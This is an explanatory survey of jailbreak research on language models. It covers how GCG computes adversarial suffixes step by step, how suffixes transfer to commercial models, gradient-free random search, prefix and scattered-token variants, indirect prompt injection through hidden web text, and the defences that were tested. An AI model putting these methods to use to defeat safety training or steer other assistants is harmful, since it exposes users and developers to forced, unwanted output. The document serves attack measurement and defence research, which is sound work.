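# Adversarial Suffixes and Context-Injection Attacks on Large Language Models

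## Appended tokens, altered context and the ways to judge them

A large language model generates text by repeatedly computing how likely each possible next token is and adding one to the passage. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. Chatbots, coding assistants and agents that handle email all work this way, so anyone who can put text into the input has some influence over the output, and an attacker can sometimes turn that influence into control. One broad method is to append a specially computed string of tokens, called an adversarial suffix, which is usually gibberish to a human reader. The other, called a context-injection attack, is to replace, edit or plant content elsewhere in what the model reads, such as an earlier turn of the conversation or a web page.

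Researchers studied adversarial attacks on image classifiers before they studied them on chatbots. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change a neural network's classification. Networks with a different design or different training data also misclassified many of these images. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the weakness to the networks' largely linear behaviour, which means that many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in the network's output. They also derived a fast way to generate such images.

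Text is harder to alter without being noticed, since changing one word can change the meaning. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided this problem by adding a sentence to the end of a paragraph and leaving the question unchanged. One system correctly named John Elway as the quarterback who played in a Super Bowl at 38. After they added a sentence about a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in a "Champ Bowl", the system answered Jeff Dean. Readable sentences like this cut the average score of 16 systems from 75% to 36%. Meaningless word sequences, which a program found by querying the model repeatedly, cut the average of four systems to 7%. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used gradients (measures of how the model's error responds to small changes in its input) to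 find short "triggers" that work on any input from a dataset. In a system that judges whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where it does follow.

### One stream of tokens

Given an input x, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a longer output t, made up of tokens t₁ to t_H, is the product of the probabilities at each step:

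p(t | x) = p(t₁ | x) · p(t₂ | x, t₁) · … · p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_{H−1})

An attacker who wants a particular output, the target t, looks for an input x that makes p(t | x) large. This probability is the product of the probabilities the model gives each target token, given the input and the target tokens before it. The attacker does this by minimising the token-forcing loss, −log p(t | x). *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses this loss to compute its suffixes. Long targets are hard to produce because the probabilities multiply. If the model gives each correct token a probability of one half, it produces a 16-token target about once in 65,000 tries.

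Chat software joins the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier turns, any documents it has fetched and the user's latest message into one sequence before the model processes any of it, although they look separate in a chat window. The model doesn't retain the conversation between turns. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that the whole history goes in again with each new message. Special formatting tokens mark who is speaking, but they are part of the same sequence. Developers train models to give the system prompt more authority than a web page, which makes some responses more likely than others but doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the system prompt when the two conflict.

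Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the style of a passage outweighed its markers in a model's internal activations. They trained a classifier on those activations to detect which marker surrounded a piece of text, using identical web text under every marker so that the classifier could learn only the markers' effect. Then they ran it on a conversation about gardening, using the open model gpt-oss-20b. The classifier gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the markers were correct, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as user text.

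A similar lack of separation once exposed databases to SQL injection, in which attackers slipped commands into fields meant for data. Programmers can now prevent this by passing input in a form that the database will never execute. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warns that language models may never get an equally complete fix, because inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'".

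### Where the attacker's tokens go

Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, tested a harmless suffix. They picked a random sequence of numbers and tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat, a small chat model from Meta, reply with it. Normally the probability of that reply was effectively zero, but after they added a computed string of 256 tokens to the user's message, the model produced the numbers every time. A person reading the string would find it meaningless and could not have guessed the reply.

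Wei and colleagues give an equally harmless example of context injection. A ChatGPT user types a message containing made-up dialogue in which the assistant has just said "abcdefghijklmnop". When asked for its last response, the model returns that string. The model never wrote it, but the input contains text that looks like a record of it doing so.

One notation covers both cases. Geiping and colleagues divide the sequence into four parts:

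(text before) + (attacker's tokens) + (text after) + (target)

In the numbers test, the text before is the system prompt and the formatting that opens the user's turn. The text after is only the formatting that opens the assistant's turn, and the target is the numbers. This is what makes the string a suffix: little or nothing stands between the attacker's tokens and the place where the model starts writing. A poisoned web page is different. The rest of the page may follow the attacker's tokens, then other search results, then perhaps a question that the attacker has never seen. To allow for that, Geiping and colleagues choose the attacker's tokens x to minimise an average over possible surroundings. With the token-forcing loss this becomes:

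minimise over x: E[ −log p(target | before + x + after) ]

where E is the average over the surroundings, and over targets too if those vary. An attacker who knows the surroundings exactly has only one case to solve.

"Suffix" and "injection" are not clear opposites, because each label mixes the position of the tokens, the method of finding them and the person who controls that part of the input. Position alone can mislead, as the alphabet trick shows. Its false dialogue sits where a suffix would, in the user's latest message with only formatting after it, but it works by passing for conversation history.

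An attacker can write a suffix by hand or plant an optimised string in the middle of a document, though people tend to picture suffixes as optimised and injections as handwritten. Jia and Liang, for example, appended readable sentences. Optimisation also doesn't guarantee a better attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that manual attacks on language models are still better than automated ones at finding the worst inputs, whereas automated attacks were better on images.

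The channel an attacker controls matters most for determining who is harmed. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes "query access", the ability to send the model messages, from "resource control", the ability to change material that the model will take in. A user with query access performs a jailbreak by getting a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. A third party with resource control can plant instructions for somebody else's assistant, and the victim is usually that assistant's user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) named this attack indirect prompt injection and showed that text hidden from the user on a web page open in Microsoft's browser could steer the browser's Bing Chat sidebar.

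### Judging strength

The most basic measure of an attack is how precisely it controls the model's output, so a success rate means little unless the target is stated. Zou and colleagues used two kinds of target: an exact string, which the model must reproduce word for word, and a behaviour, which counts as achieved if the model makes any reasonable attempt to carry out a forbidden request. Against Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, an older optimiser called AutoPrompt succeeded on 95% of the behaviours but only 25% of the exact strings. GCG, the method Zou and colleagues introduced, succeeded on 99% and 88%.

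The effort an attack requires can be measured by the number of tokens the attacker has to insert and by the computation used. When Wallace and colleagues attacked a system that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, its accuracy on positive reviews fell from 86% to 46% with one added word, to 29% with three and to 13% with ten. In its standard setting, GCG runs for 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each, so optimizing a single 20-token suffix takes 256,000 evaluations.

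A string that works only once has to repay all of that in one use, so it matters how widely the result applies. A universal attack works across many inputs. Zou and colleagues computed one suffix on 25 requests and then tried it on 100 new ones; it succeeded on 98% of them with Vicuna-7B and 84% with Llama-2-7B-chat. Transfer means success on a model other than the one the attacker used for the computation, and it is far less dependable. One suffix that they computed on open models worked on 47.4% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 1.8% of requests to Claude 2. (All of these figures date from 2023 and describe models of that time.)

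The success rate is also less simple than it sounds. Suppose two attackers each try to get four requests past a model, with five attempts at each request.

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Request 4 | Success per attempt | Success per test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 20 = 15% | 3 of 4 = 75% |
| Attack B | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 20 = 25% | 1 of 4 = 25% |

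B has the higher success rate per attempt, but when a test case counts as a success if any of five attempts works, A's rate is three times B's. The ranking changes only because successes are counted differently. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1% and K = 392, that is 98%.

The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A method called Generation Exploitation scored 89% against 31% for GCG on the same Llama-2 model, but it was scored on the best of 392 outputs per request, while GCG had only one. Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the 7B version of Llama-2 chat without an attack. They sent it 160 unaltered requests 50 times each, with the randomness of its output turned up high,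 and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Any method that reports its best of 50 outputs should have to exceed that 83% baseline.

The right measure of success depends on the attacker. Someone typing prompts directly can retry many times and needs only one success, so the fair measure is the share of test cases in which at least one attempt succeeds. Someone who plants a string in a web page may get only one attempt per victim, so the success rate per attempt is the relevant measure.

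Errors in judging outputs add a further distortion. If the true success rate is α, the rate a study should expect to report is

(share of real successes that the judge recognises) · α + (share of failures that it mistakes for successes) · (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues work through an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. Because the judge's errors lean in different directions on the two models, the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. A difference of a few points between two papers that use different judges is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

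### Judging realism

Research on images conventionally limited attackers to changing each pixel by at most a fixed amount, often 8/255 of its range. Rando and colleagues observe that research on language models has no equivalent limit, since harmful output is undesirable whatever input produced it. Almost any text therefore counts as a legitimate attack, and researchers have to argue case by case whether a real attacker could have used it.

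Access to the model is the easiest part to specify. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) separates three levels. An attacker with white-box access has the weights and can compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access and scores can only send queries, but sees the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens. In the most restricted setting, the attacker sees only the generated text. White-box access is realistic against a model whose weights anyone can download. Against a closed commercial model, an attacker with only a gradient method has to rely on transfer from another model. Nasr and colleagues also grant their attackers plenty of computing power, arguing that a defence offers no real security if it can be broken with a day of computing on a cluster of graphics processors. That is a sensible rule for testing defences, but it doesn't establish whether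 anyone would spend the money.

The channel through which an attacker reaches the model needs the same scrutiny. Wei and colleagues note that a programmer using the model's API, the interface for software, can often supply the conversation history directly and write anything into it. A person using the website controls only the current message and has to make the false history convincing within it. A forged turn that is trivial to insert through the API can therefore be difficult to imitate on the website. A planted document has no effect until the application retrieves it.

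Readability matters when a person or program inspects the input. People can spot gibberish, and filters can detect it by measuring perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is under a language model. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) therefore evaluates attacks on both readability and the computation they require. In the Bing Chat demonstration, however, the user never saw the hidden text, so its wording could not have alerted them.

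The hardest question to settle is whether a real attacker would want the result. No one benefits from making a chatbot recite random numbers, but Geiping and colleagues treat that test as a prototype. They then use the same kind of optimisation to make a model reveal its system prompt or send the user a link of the attacker's choosing. Exact control over the output can also be of little use. Rando and colleagues note that a user can often get a harmful sentence out of a model by asking it to repeat that sentence, which gives the user nothing new. The same words become useful to an attacker when they reach someone who did not ask for them, or when a program treats them as a command.

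## GCG: an optimised suffix, and the same tokens in other positions

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the best-known way to compute an adversarial suffix. Zou and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and many later attacks reuse its loss, its search or both. The attacker starts with a request the model would normally refuse and adds a string of filler tokens after it. GCG then keeps the request fixed and changes the filler one token at a time until the model is likely to begin its reply with the target. GCG needs white-box access because its search uses gradients.

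### One step of the search

Gradients are easy to use on images because a pixel can become slightly brighter or darker. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change "river" slightly and can only replace it with another token. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a 20-token suffix has around 640,000 possible single-token swaps. Testing them all to find the best one would mean running the model around 640,000 times to change one token.

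GCG uses the gradient to guess which swaps are worth testing. The model receives each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, where the current token's entry is 1 and all the others are 0. The calculation would also work with fractions, so the loss has a gradient with respect to every entry. Write g(i, v) for the gradient of token v's entry at position i. If c is the token now in that position, swapping it for v should change the loss by roughly

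g(i, v) − g(i, c)

A single gradient calculation gives this estimate for all 640,000 swaps. The estimate is rough, because a gradient describes the effect of a very small change and swapping a token is a large one. GCG therefore uses it only to draw up a shortlist:

1. Compute the loss on the target, and its gradient at every position in the suffix.
2. For each position, shortlist the k tokens with the most negative gradients.
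3. Draw a random batch of B swaps from the shortlists.
4. Run the model on each of the B altered suffixes to get its exact loss.
5. Make the swap with the lowest exact loss and start again.

Here is one step with invented numbers. The vocabulary has six tokens (kite, moss, plus, river, seven and tin) and the suffix is "tin tin". The loss is 4.0, so the model gives the target a probability of e^−4.0, or 1.8%. Each shortlist holds two tokens, and the batch holds three of the four shortlisted swaps.

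| Swap | Estimated change | Estimated loss | Exact loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1: tin → seven | −1.4 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| Position 1: tin → moss | −0.9 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Position 2: tin → kite | −1.1 | 2.9 | not in the batch |
| Position 2: tin → river | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The swap with the best estimate, "seven", raises the loss. "River" had the worst estimate of the four but gives the lowest exact loss in the batch, so the suffix becomes "tin river" and the target's probability rises to 4.5%. "Kite" might have lowered the loss further, but the random draw left it out. GCG would have made the best swap in the batch even if all three had raised the loss, so the loss can rise at some steps before falling later in the run.

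AutoPrompt, the older optimiser, differs mainly in that it chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there. In the example, if it had happened to choose position 1, the lowest loss available would have been 3.5. When Zou and colleagues gave both methods the same batch size and tried to make Llama-2-7B-chat produce exact strings, GCG succeeded on 57% of the strings and AutoPrompt on 3%.

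With the standard k of 256, the shortlists for a 20-token suffix contain 5,120 swaps, and GCG tests a batch of 512 of them at each step. This takes 256,000 evaluations over a whole run, compared with 320 million if GCG tested every possible swap at each step.

That is still a lot of computing for 20 tokens. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) treat each position in the suffix as a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, instead of testing swaps one by one. At each step they multiply every probability by exp(−η × gradient), where η sets the step size, and rescale the results to add up to 1, so all positions can change at once. They then take the most probable token at every position and keep the best suffix found so far. On five open models, the method succeeded more often and converged faster than three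 rival methods. AI agents have since found stronger optimisers too.

### Why the target is an agreeable opening

In Zou and colleagues' test of exact strings, the attacker's tokens made up the entire user message, and the target was a harmful sentence averaging 16 tokens. In their test of behaviours, the tokens followed a harmful request, and the target was only an opening phrase in which the model agrees and repeats the request. The model then generated the rest of the reply without a target.

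They had two reasons for not dictating the whole answer. A request usually has many acceptable answers, and the one the attacker writes may be far less likely than others the model could give. A dictated answer also fits only one request, which rules out a suffix that works on many. More practically, someone who wants information from a model can't write the answer into the target, because they don't have it yet.

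An opening phrase avoids all this, provided the model continues as it began. Zou and colleagues describe the model as switching into a "mode" in which it then complies. They explain that the phrase has to repeat the request because, if the target were only "Sure", the search might find a suffix containing an instruction to forget the question and tell a joke. That suffix would make "Sure" very likely but would be useless to the attacker.

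However, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, found suffixes that made a model agree in its first words and then refuse. This may partly explain why GCG did no better on behaviours (56%) than on exact strings (57%) with Llama-2-7B-chat. AutoPrompt reached 45% on behaviours with the same model, so the two optimisers again look much closer on behaviours than on exact strings.

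### Universal suffixes and uneven transfer

To compute a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues add up the gradients and losses over several requests and choose the swap that lowers the total loss. They start with one request and add the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using all of them from the start. With 25 requests, each candidate may need up to 25 evaluations, so a run can require up to 6.4 million evaluations. On Llama-2-7B-chat, one shared suffix succeeded on 88% of the 25 requests, compared with a 56% success rate for suffixes that GCG computed for one request at a time.

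The same method can optimise a suffix on several models together, as long as they share a vocabulary. Zou and colleagues computed suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna, and another on Vicuna and Guanaco, also an open chat model. They then tested these suffixes on the commercial models of 2023, using 388 new requests.

| Success rate | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
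| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suffix from Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
| Any of the suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

People tend to quote the bottom row, but it counts a request as a success if any of several suffixes works. The PaLM 2 figures use an even looser standard, because the researchers also checked eight replies to each prompt and needed only one to comply. Joining three suffixes raised the success rate against GPT-3.5 but lowered it against GPT-4, which more often failed to understand the long input and asked the user to clarify.

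Zou and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5 did badly because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies, and that GPT-3.5's safety training had little to do with the result. Research on images had already shown that attacks transfer well between a model and others trained to imitate it. The experiment included no model trained to imitate Claude, and Claude's chat website also seemed to screen messages before the model answered. Transfer improved over the first half of a search and then declined while the loss on the open models kept falling, which suggests that the suffix was becoming too closely fitted to them.

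More recent commercial models have resisted transferred suffixes much better. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) computed a universal GCG suffix on Vicuna-7B and tried it on the same 388 requests. It succeeded on 70% of them with Vicuna, 3.1% with GPT-3.5, 1.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and none with GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate on GPT-3.5 had been around a third in 2023, but the fall is hard to interpret because the two studies used different suffixes and judges and perhaps different versions of the model. The zero success rates on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro show that an ordinary GCG suffix from one small open model was no longer a practical attack on these systems, which newer models have since replaced.

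In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) studied why some suffixes transfer to other requests and others do not. For each of four open models, they computed 10,000 GCG suffixes, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests, and tested how well they worked on the other requests. Some suffixes failed on the request they were computed for but succeeded on others. Similarity in meaning between requests did little to predict whether a suffix would transfer.

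A much better predictor came from the model's internal activations. Earlier research had found that models have a "refusal direction", which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding this direction to the activations makes a model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. Ball and colleagues define the push of a suffix as

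push = a(request) · r − a(request + suffix) · r

where r is the refusal direction and a is the activation at the end of the instruction. A large push means that the suffix has made the request look less like something to refuse. In a regression with several factors, increasing the push by one standard deviation multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama 3.2, 21 on Qwen2.5 and 37 on Llama 2, with the other factors at their averages. For Vicuna, how strongly the request itself pointed in the refusal direction mattered even more.

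Ball and colleagues then added the push to GCG's loss to try to improve the attack. On Llama 3.2, the average suffix's success rate rose from 1.4% of requests to 2.1% at the best setting, but larger weights on the push made the attack less successful than it was without the push. The push helps to explain transfer, but adding it to the loss has so far done little to increase transfer. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which is harder to jailbreak, worked on Qwen2.5 much more often than suffixes from Qwen2.5 worked on Llama 3.2. In the latter case, there were too few successes for any factor in the regression to be significant.

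### Searching without gradients

Even if transfer is unreliable, suffix attacks can threaten closed models that don't reveal their gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, showed that an attacker doesn't need gradients if the model's provider reveals output probabilities. Their method, random search, starts with a 25-token suffix, changes a few neighbouring tokens at random, and keeps the change if the word "Sure" becomes more likely as the first token of the reply. It does this up to 10,000 times, with up to ten restarts, though one was usually enough. A single search needs about a twenty-fifth as many evaluations as a standard GCG run.

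Andriushchenko and colleagues also rely on a long handwritten template, which contains the request and tells the model how to begin and structure its reply. The template keeps the model on the original request, which also addresses the risk of aiming at "Sure" alone. They tested 50 requests and counted a success only when GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave the reply the highest possible score.

| Model | Template alone | With random search | With search from a reused suffix |
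|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | not needed | not needed |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | not reported | 96% |
| GPT-4o, custom template | 72% | not reported | 100% |

In the last column, the search starts from a suffix that has already worked on an easier request. The search clearly mattered on the Llama models, where the template achieved nothing by itself, but on GPT-3.5 Turbo the template worked without it. The standard template failed completely on GPT-4o, and most of the eventual success came from rewriting it by hand.

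R2D2's developers trained this open model to resist GCG. The standard template with random search succeeded only 12% of the time, but a different template, which included an example of a harmful answer to imitate, succeeded 90% of the time without search and 100% with it. The model had learned to refuse a request followed by gibberish but was still vulnerable to other kinds of prompt.

Random search depends on which token probabilities the provider's interface returns. OpenAI's returned only those of the 20 most likely tokens, which was enough because the template could usually get "Sure" into the top 20. Noise in the probabilities was a bigger problem. When Andriushchenko and colleagues sent GPT-4 Turbo the same query 1,000 times, the reported probabilities varied, so the search could keep a change that only seemed to help.

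Anthropic revealed no token probabilities, so random search couldn't be used on Claude. Andriushchenko and colleagues instead tried the template with suffixes optimised on GPT-4. These succeeded on every request with Claude 3 Sonnet and on none with Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. But Anthropic's interface let users write the beginning of Claude's reply, so they could supply an agreeable opening without a suffix. Combined with the template, this worked on every Claude model tested, although the judge wrongly counted some of Claude 2.1's replies as harmful.

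### The same tokens at the front

GCG puts its tokens at the end of the request by convention, but the loss and gradient can be computed for tokens anywhere in the input. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) kept the same optimiser and moved the tokens to the front. They attacked five open models with 100 harmful requests, computing a prefix and a suffix for each. They then tried each string in the other position without recomputing it, and counted an attack as successful if either placement worked.

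| Model | Prefix | Prefix, both places tried | Suffix | Suffix, both places tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral-7B | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama-2-7B | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna-7B | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Neither position is better in general. Prefixes did better on Qwen and suffixes on Mistral, and the gaps on the other three models are small enough to be due to chance in a sample of 100. The Qwen result alone undermines the assumption that testing suffixes is sufficient. A developer who tested only suffixes on Qwen would have measured a success rate of 45%, when equally simple prefixes achieved 60%.

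Trying the string in both positions added 16 points for prefixes on Vicuna, nine on Mistral and five on DeepSeek, but one point or none in six of the ten cases. Part of any gain comes from having a second attempt. A fairer comparison would give the attacker two different suffixes, to test whether moving one string helps more than computing another. Moving a string takes less computation because it needs no further optimisation.

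The second placement made a larger difference when Eddoubi and colleagues tested strings optimised on one model against another. Suffixes from Llama-2 succeeded on 24% of requests to Vicuna in their original position and on 73% when a success in either position counted. The second placement didn't help against the more resistant models. No string from the other four models worked on more than 1% of requests to Llama-2 in either position, and the best result against Qwen was 5%.

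### Tokens spread through the request

Jeong and colleagues go further and split up the attacker's tokens. A request of L tokens has L + 1 slots where new tokens could go: before the first token, between any two, or after the last. In a preliminary test on Llama-2-7B, they put five tokens into one slot at a time, ran GCG for 100 steps, and recorded the final loss for every slot in 50 requests. The slot at the end never had the lowest loss, which shows that the end has no special advantage. This is only weak evidence that the end is worse than other slots, because if each request had 15 equally good slots, the end would be expected to have the lowest loss only about three times in 50.

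Running GCG in every slot would be far too slow for a real attack, so Jeong and colleagues looked for a quick way to predict which slots are vulnerable. They used attention weights, which indicate how much each token in a language model draws on the tokens before it. They inserted a dummy token into every slot, ran the model once, and measured how much attention the dummies received from the formatting tokens just before the reply. This vulnerability score takes about a fifth of a second to compute. Slots with high scores tended to end up with low losses, and the ranking of slots remained similar after optimisation.

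Their attack, SlotGCG, converts the scores into shares and divides the 20 tokens among the slots accordingly. Ordinary GCG then optimises the tokens where they stand. Here is how it compared with ordinary suffixes on 50 requests:

| Model | GCG suffix | SlotGCG | Mean steps to success, GCG | Mean steps to success, SlotGCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 80% | 138 | 41 |
| Llama-2-13B | 58% | 78% | 142 | 38 |
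| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 82% | 79 | 19 |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 86% | 25 | 19 |
| Vicuna-7B | 80% | 86% | 23 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 68% | 29 | 31 |

Spreading the tokens out helped a lot on the three Llama models and made little or no difference elsewhere. The gain on Llama-2-7B is unlikely to be luck, because over five random seeds GCG ranged from 44% to 68% and SlotGCG from 70% to 86%. There was no gain on Qwen, although Eddoubi and colleagues found a clear advantage for prefixes on the same model. Their suffix success rate on Qwen was much lower than in the SlotGCG study (45% against 68%), so the two studies' figures are not directly comparable.

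Such differences come partly from how success is judged. Jeong and colleagues stopped each search when GPT-4 judged the attack successful, and people then checked the replies. On Qwen, GPT-4 counted 98% of GCG's attacks as successes, but the human check lowered that to 68%. Each false positive also ended a search that might have succeeded later, so the final figures may understate what both attacks could do.

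The scattered tokens were harder for some defences to remove. Erase-and-check deletes up to 20 tokens from the end of a prompt and examines what remains. It can remove a 20-token suffix entirely, and it reduced GCG's success rate to zero, but SlotGCG still succeeded 52% of the time. SmoothLLM makes random changes to several copies of the prompt and takes a majority vote. In one setting, it let through 44% of GCG's attacks and 86% of SlotGCG's. SlotGCG's rate was higher than the 80% it achieved with no defence, apparently because SmoothLLM blocked weak attacks that would otherwise have triggered GPT-4's false alarms, so the search continued until it found better ones.

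Other defences worked equally well wherever the tokens were placed. Llama Guard, a separate model that screens for harmful content, let through 16% of attacks of each kind. A perplexity filter stopped every one, because the tokens are still gibberish when scattered through a sentence.

A universal version of SlotGCG, computed on Vicuna-7B, transferred to GPT-3.5 on 51% of requests, compared with 3% for the ordinary suffix. It rarely worked on newer commercial models, succeeding on 1.8% of requests to GPT-4o and 3.6% to Gemini 2.5 Pro. A variant with a different loss achieved the highest rate on any of these newer models, 6.7%.

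### Attention as an explanation

Jeong and colleagues took the idea for their vulnerability score partly from Ben-Tov and colleagues, who had studied why some suffixes work on many requests and others on few. Ben-Tov and colleagues used GCG to compute 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, optimising each for a single request. They then tried the suffixes on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of them, and the best worked on between 20% and 60%.

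The researchers first looked for the route by which a suffix affects the reply. In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, they stopped the formatting tokens that open the assistant's turn from attending to the suffix, so that no information could pass directly from the suffix to those tokens. Almost every jailbreak failed. Blocking other routes, such as the one from the suffix to the opening words of the reply, only occasionally had an effect.

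A suffix does more than make the model open its response agreeably. When Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote the agreeable opening into the response themselves and blocked the same route again, more than 60% of the jailbreaks still failed for most suffixes. They also ran the experiment in reverse, copying the attention output at the formatting tokens from a successful attack into a failed attack on the same request. In most of 300 such pairs, the failed attack then succeeded.

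Next they measured how strongly the suffix dominates this route. In each layer, the attention output at the last formatting token is a sum of contributions from all the tokens it can draw on. If y is that total and y_S is the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

dominance = (y_S · y) / (y · y)

The tokens' scores add up to 1. GCG suffixes had scores more than 1.5 times as high as those of other kinds of added text, including handwritten jailbreaks, while the harmful request contributed almost nothing in the later layers. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

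Suffixes with higher dominance also tended to work on more requests. The rank correlation was moderate, at 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest. The correlation also appeared among attacks that the model had refused, so it was not simply a by-product of success.

To test whether dominance causes a suffix to be universal or is only correlated with it, Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewards attention from the formatting tokens to the suffix. Each suffix was still optimised for a single request, but the average suffix now worked on 21% of requests instead of 11% on Gemma2, and on 9.5% instead of 2.1% on Llama 3.1. The gain on Qwen2.5 was smaller, from 35% to 39%.

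As a defence, they also tried the opposite, reducing the strongest 1% of the contributions from the user's message at the formatting tokens to a tenth of their size. On a set of jailbreaks that had succeeded 60% of the time, this cut the success rate to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two general benchmarks fell by at most about two points. However, these suffixes came from attacks on the unprotected models, and an attacker who ran GCG against the modified model might find suffixes that work in some other way.

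Eddoubi and colleagues' results suggest that adversarial prefixes can work differently from suffixes. In successful attacks on Llama-2, they found that suffixes received a lot of attention in the later layers, as Ben-Tov and colleagues would predict, but prefixes did not. The model complied even though the request received more attention than the prefix in most layers. The prefix received more attention in the early layers than in the later ones, but this did not account for every case. A defence or detector that looks for tokens with unusually high attention in the later layers could therefore miss an equally effective prefix.

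Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated contributions to the last formatting token, whereas Eddoubi and colleagues averaged the attention weights from the tokens of the target reply. A high attention weight doesn't always mean a large contribution, so the results don't directly contradict each other.

The order of the tokens may explain this. A token can draw only on the tokens before it. A suffix comes after the request, so it can't change how the model represents the request's words and has to compete with them for influence over the formatting tokens. Every word of the request can draw on a prefix, so the prefix may change how the model represents the request before the formatting tokens draw on it. Attention that seems to go to the request would then also carry the prefix's influence. Ben-Tov and colleagues' blocking experiment could test this explanation. If it is right, blocking the request's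 attention to the prefix should make the jailbreak fail.

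## Counting the tokens needed to control an output

Most GCG studies fix the length of the attacker's string, often at 20 tokens, and report how often it works. Two experiments from 2023 varied the length to find out how many tokens an attacker needs to produce a chosen output. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) added up to ten tokens in front of a passage without changing the passage. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, Fort (2025) overwrote the beginning of a passage, which gives the attacker more tokens and also removes some of the original text. Fort first reported these measurements in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023).

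### Reachable outputs

Bhargava and colleagues borrow their terms from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system towards a desired state. The existing text x₀ is the starting state, the added tokens u are the control input, and y is the output. The reachable set contains every output that some control input can produce from that starting state. With at most k added tokens, it is

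R_k(x₀) = { y : some u of at most k tokens makes the model produce y after u + x₀ }

The model always picks its most likely token here, so the same input always gives the same output. An output belongs to the reachable set if at least one string produces it, even if that string is hard to find.

A model would be fully controllable if every output were reachable from every text. Nobody can check this, so Bhargava and colleagues use a statistical version. Given a dataset of texts paired with targets, they call a model k-ε controllable if at most a fraction ε of the targets can't be reached by adding k or fewer tokens. For example, if ten tokens are enough for 97 pairs out of 100, then k is 10 and ε is 0.03. The result depends on the choice of targets as well as the model.

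The number of possible inputs limits the reachable set. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an attacker who adds one token has 50,000 inputs to choose from, but there are 2.5 billion possible two-token outputs, so no search method could force all of them. To be able to force any output of t tokens, an attacker needs at least t tokens. One token can still trigger a long output, such as a poem the model has memorised, but the attacker can't freely choose which output.

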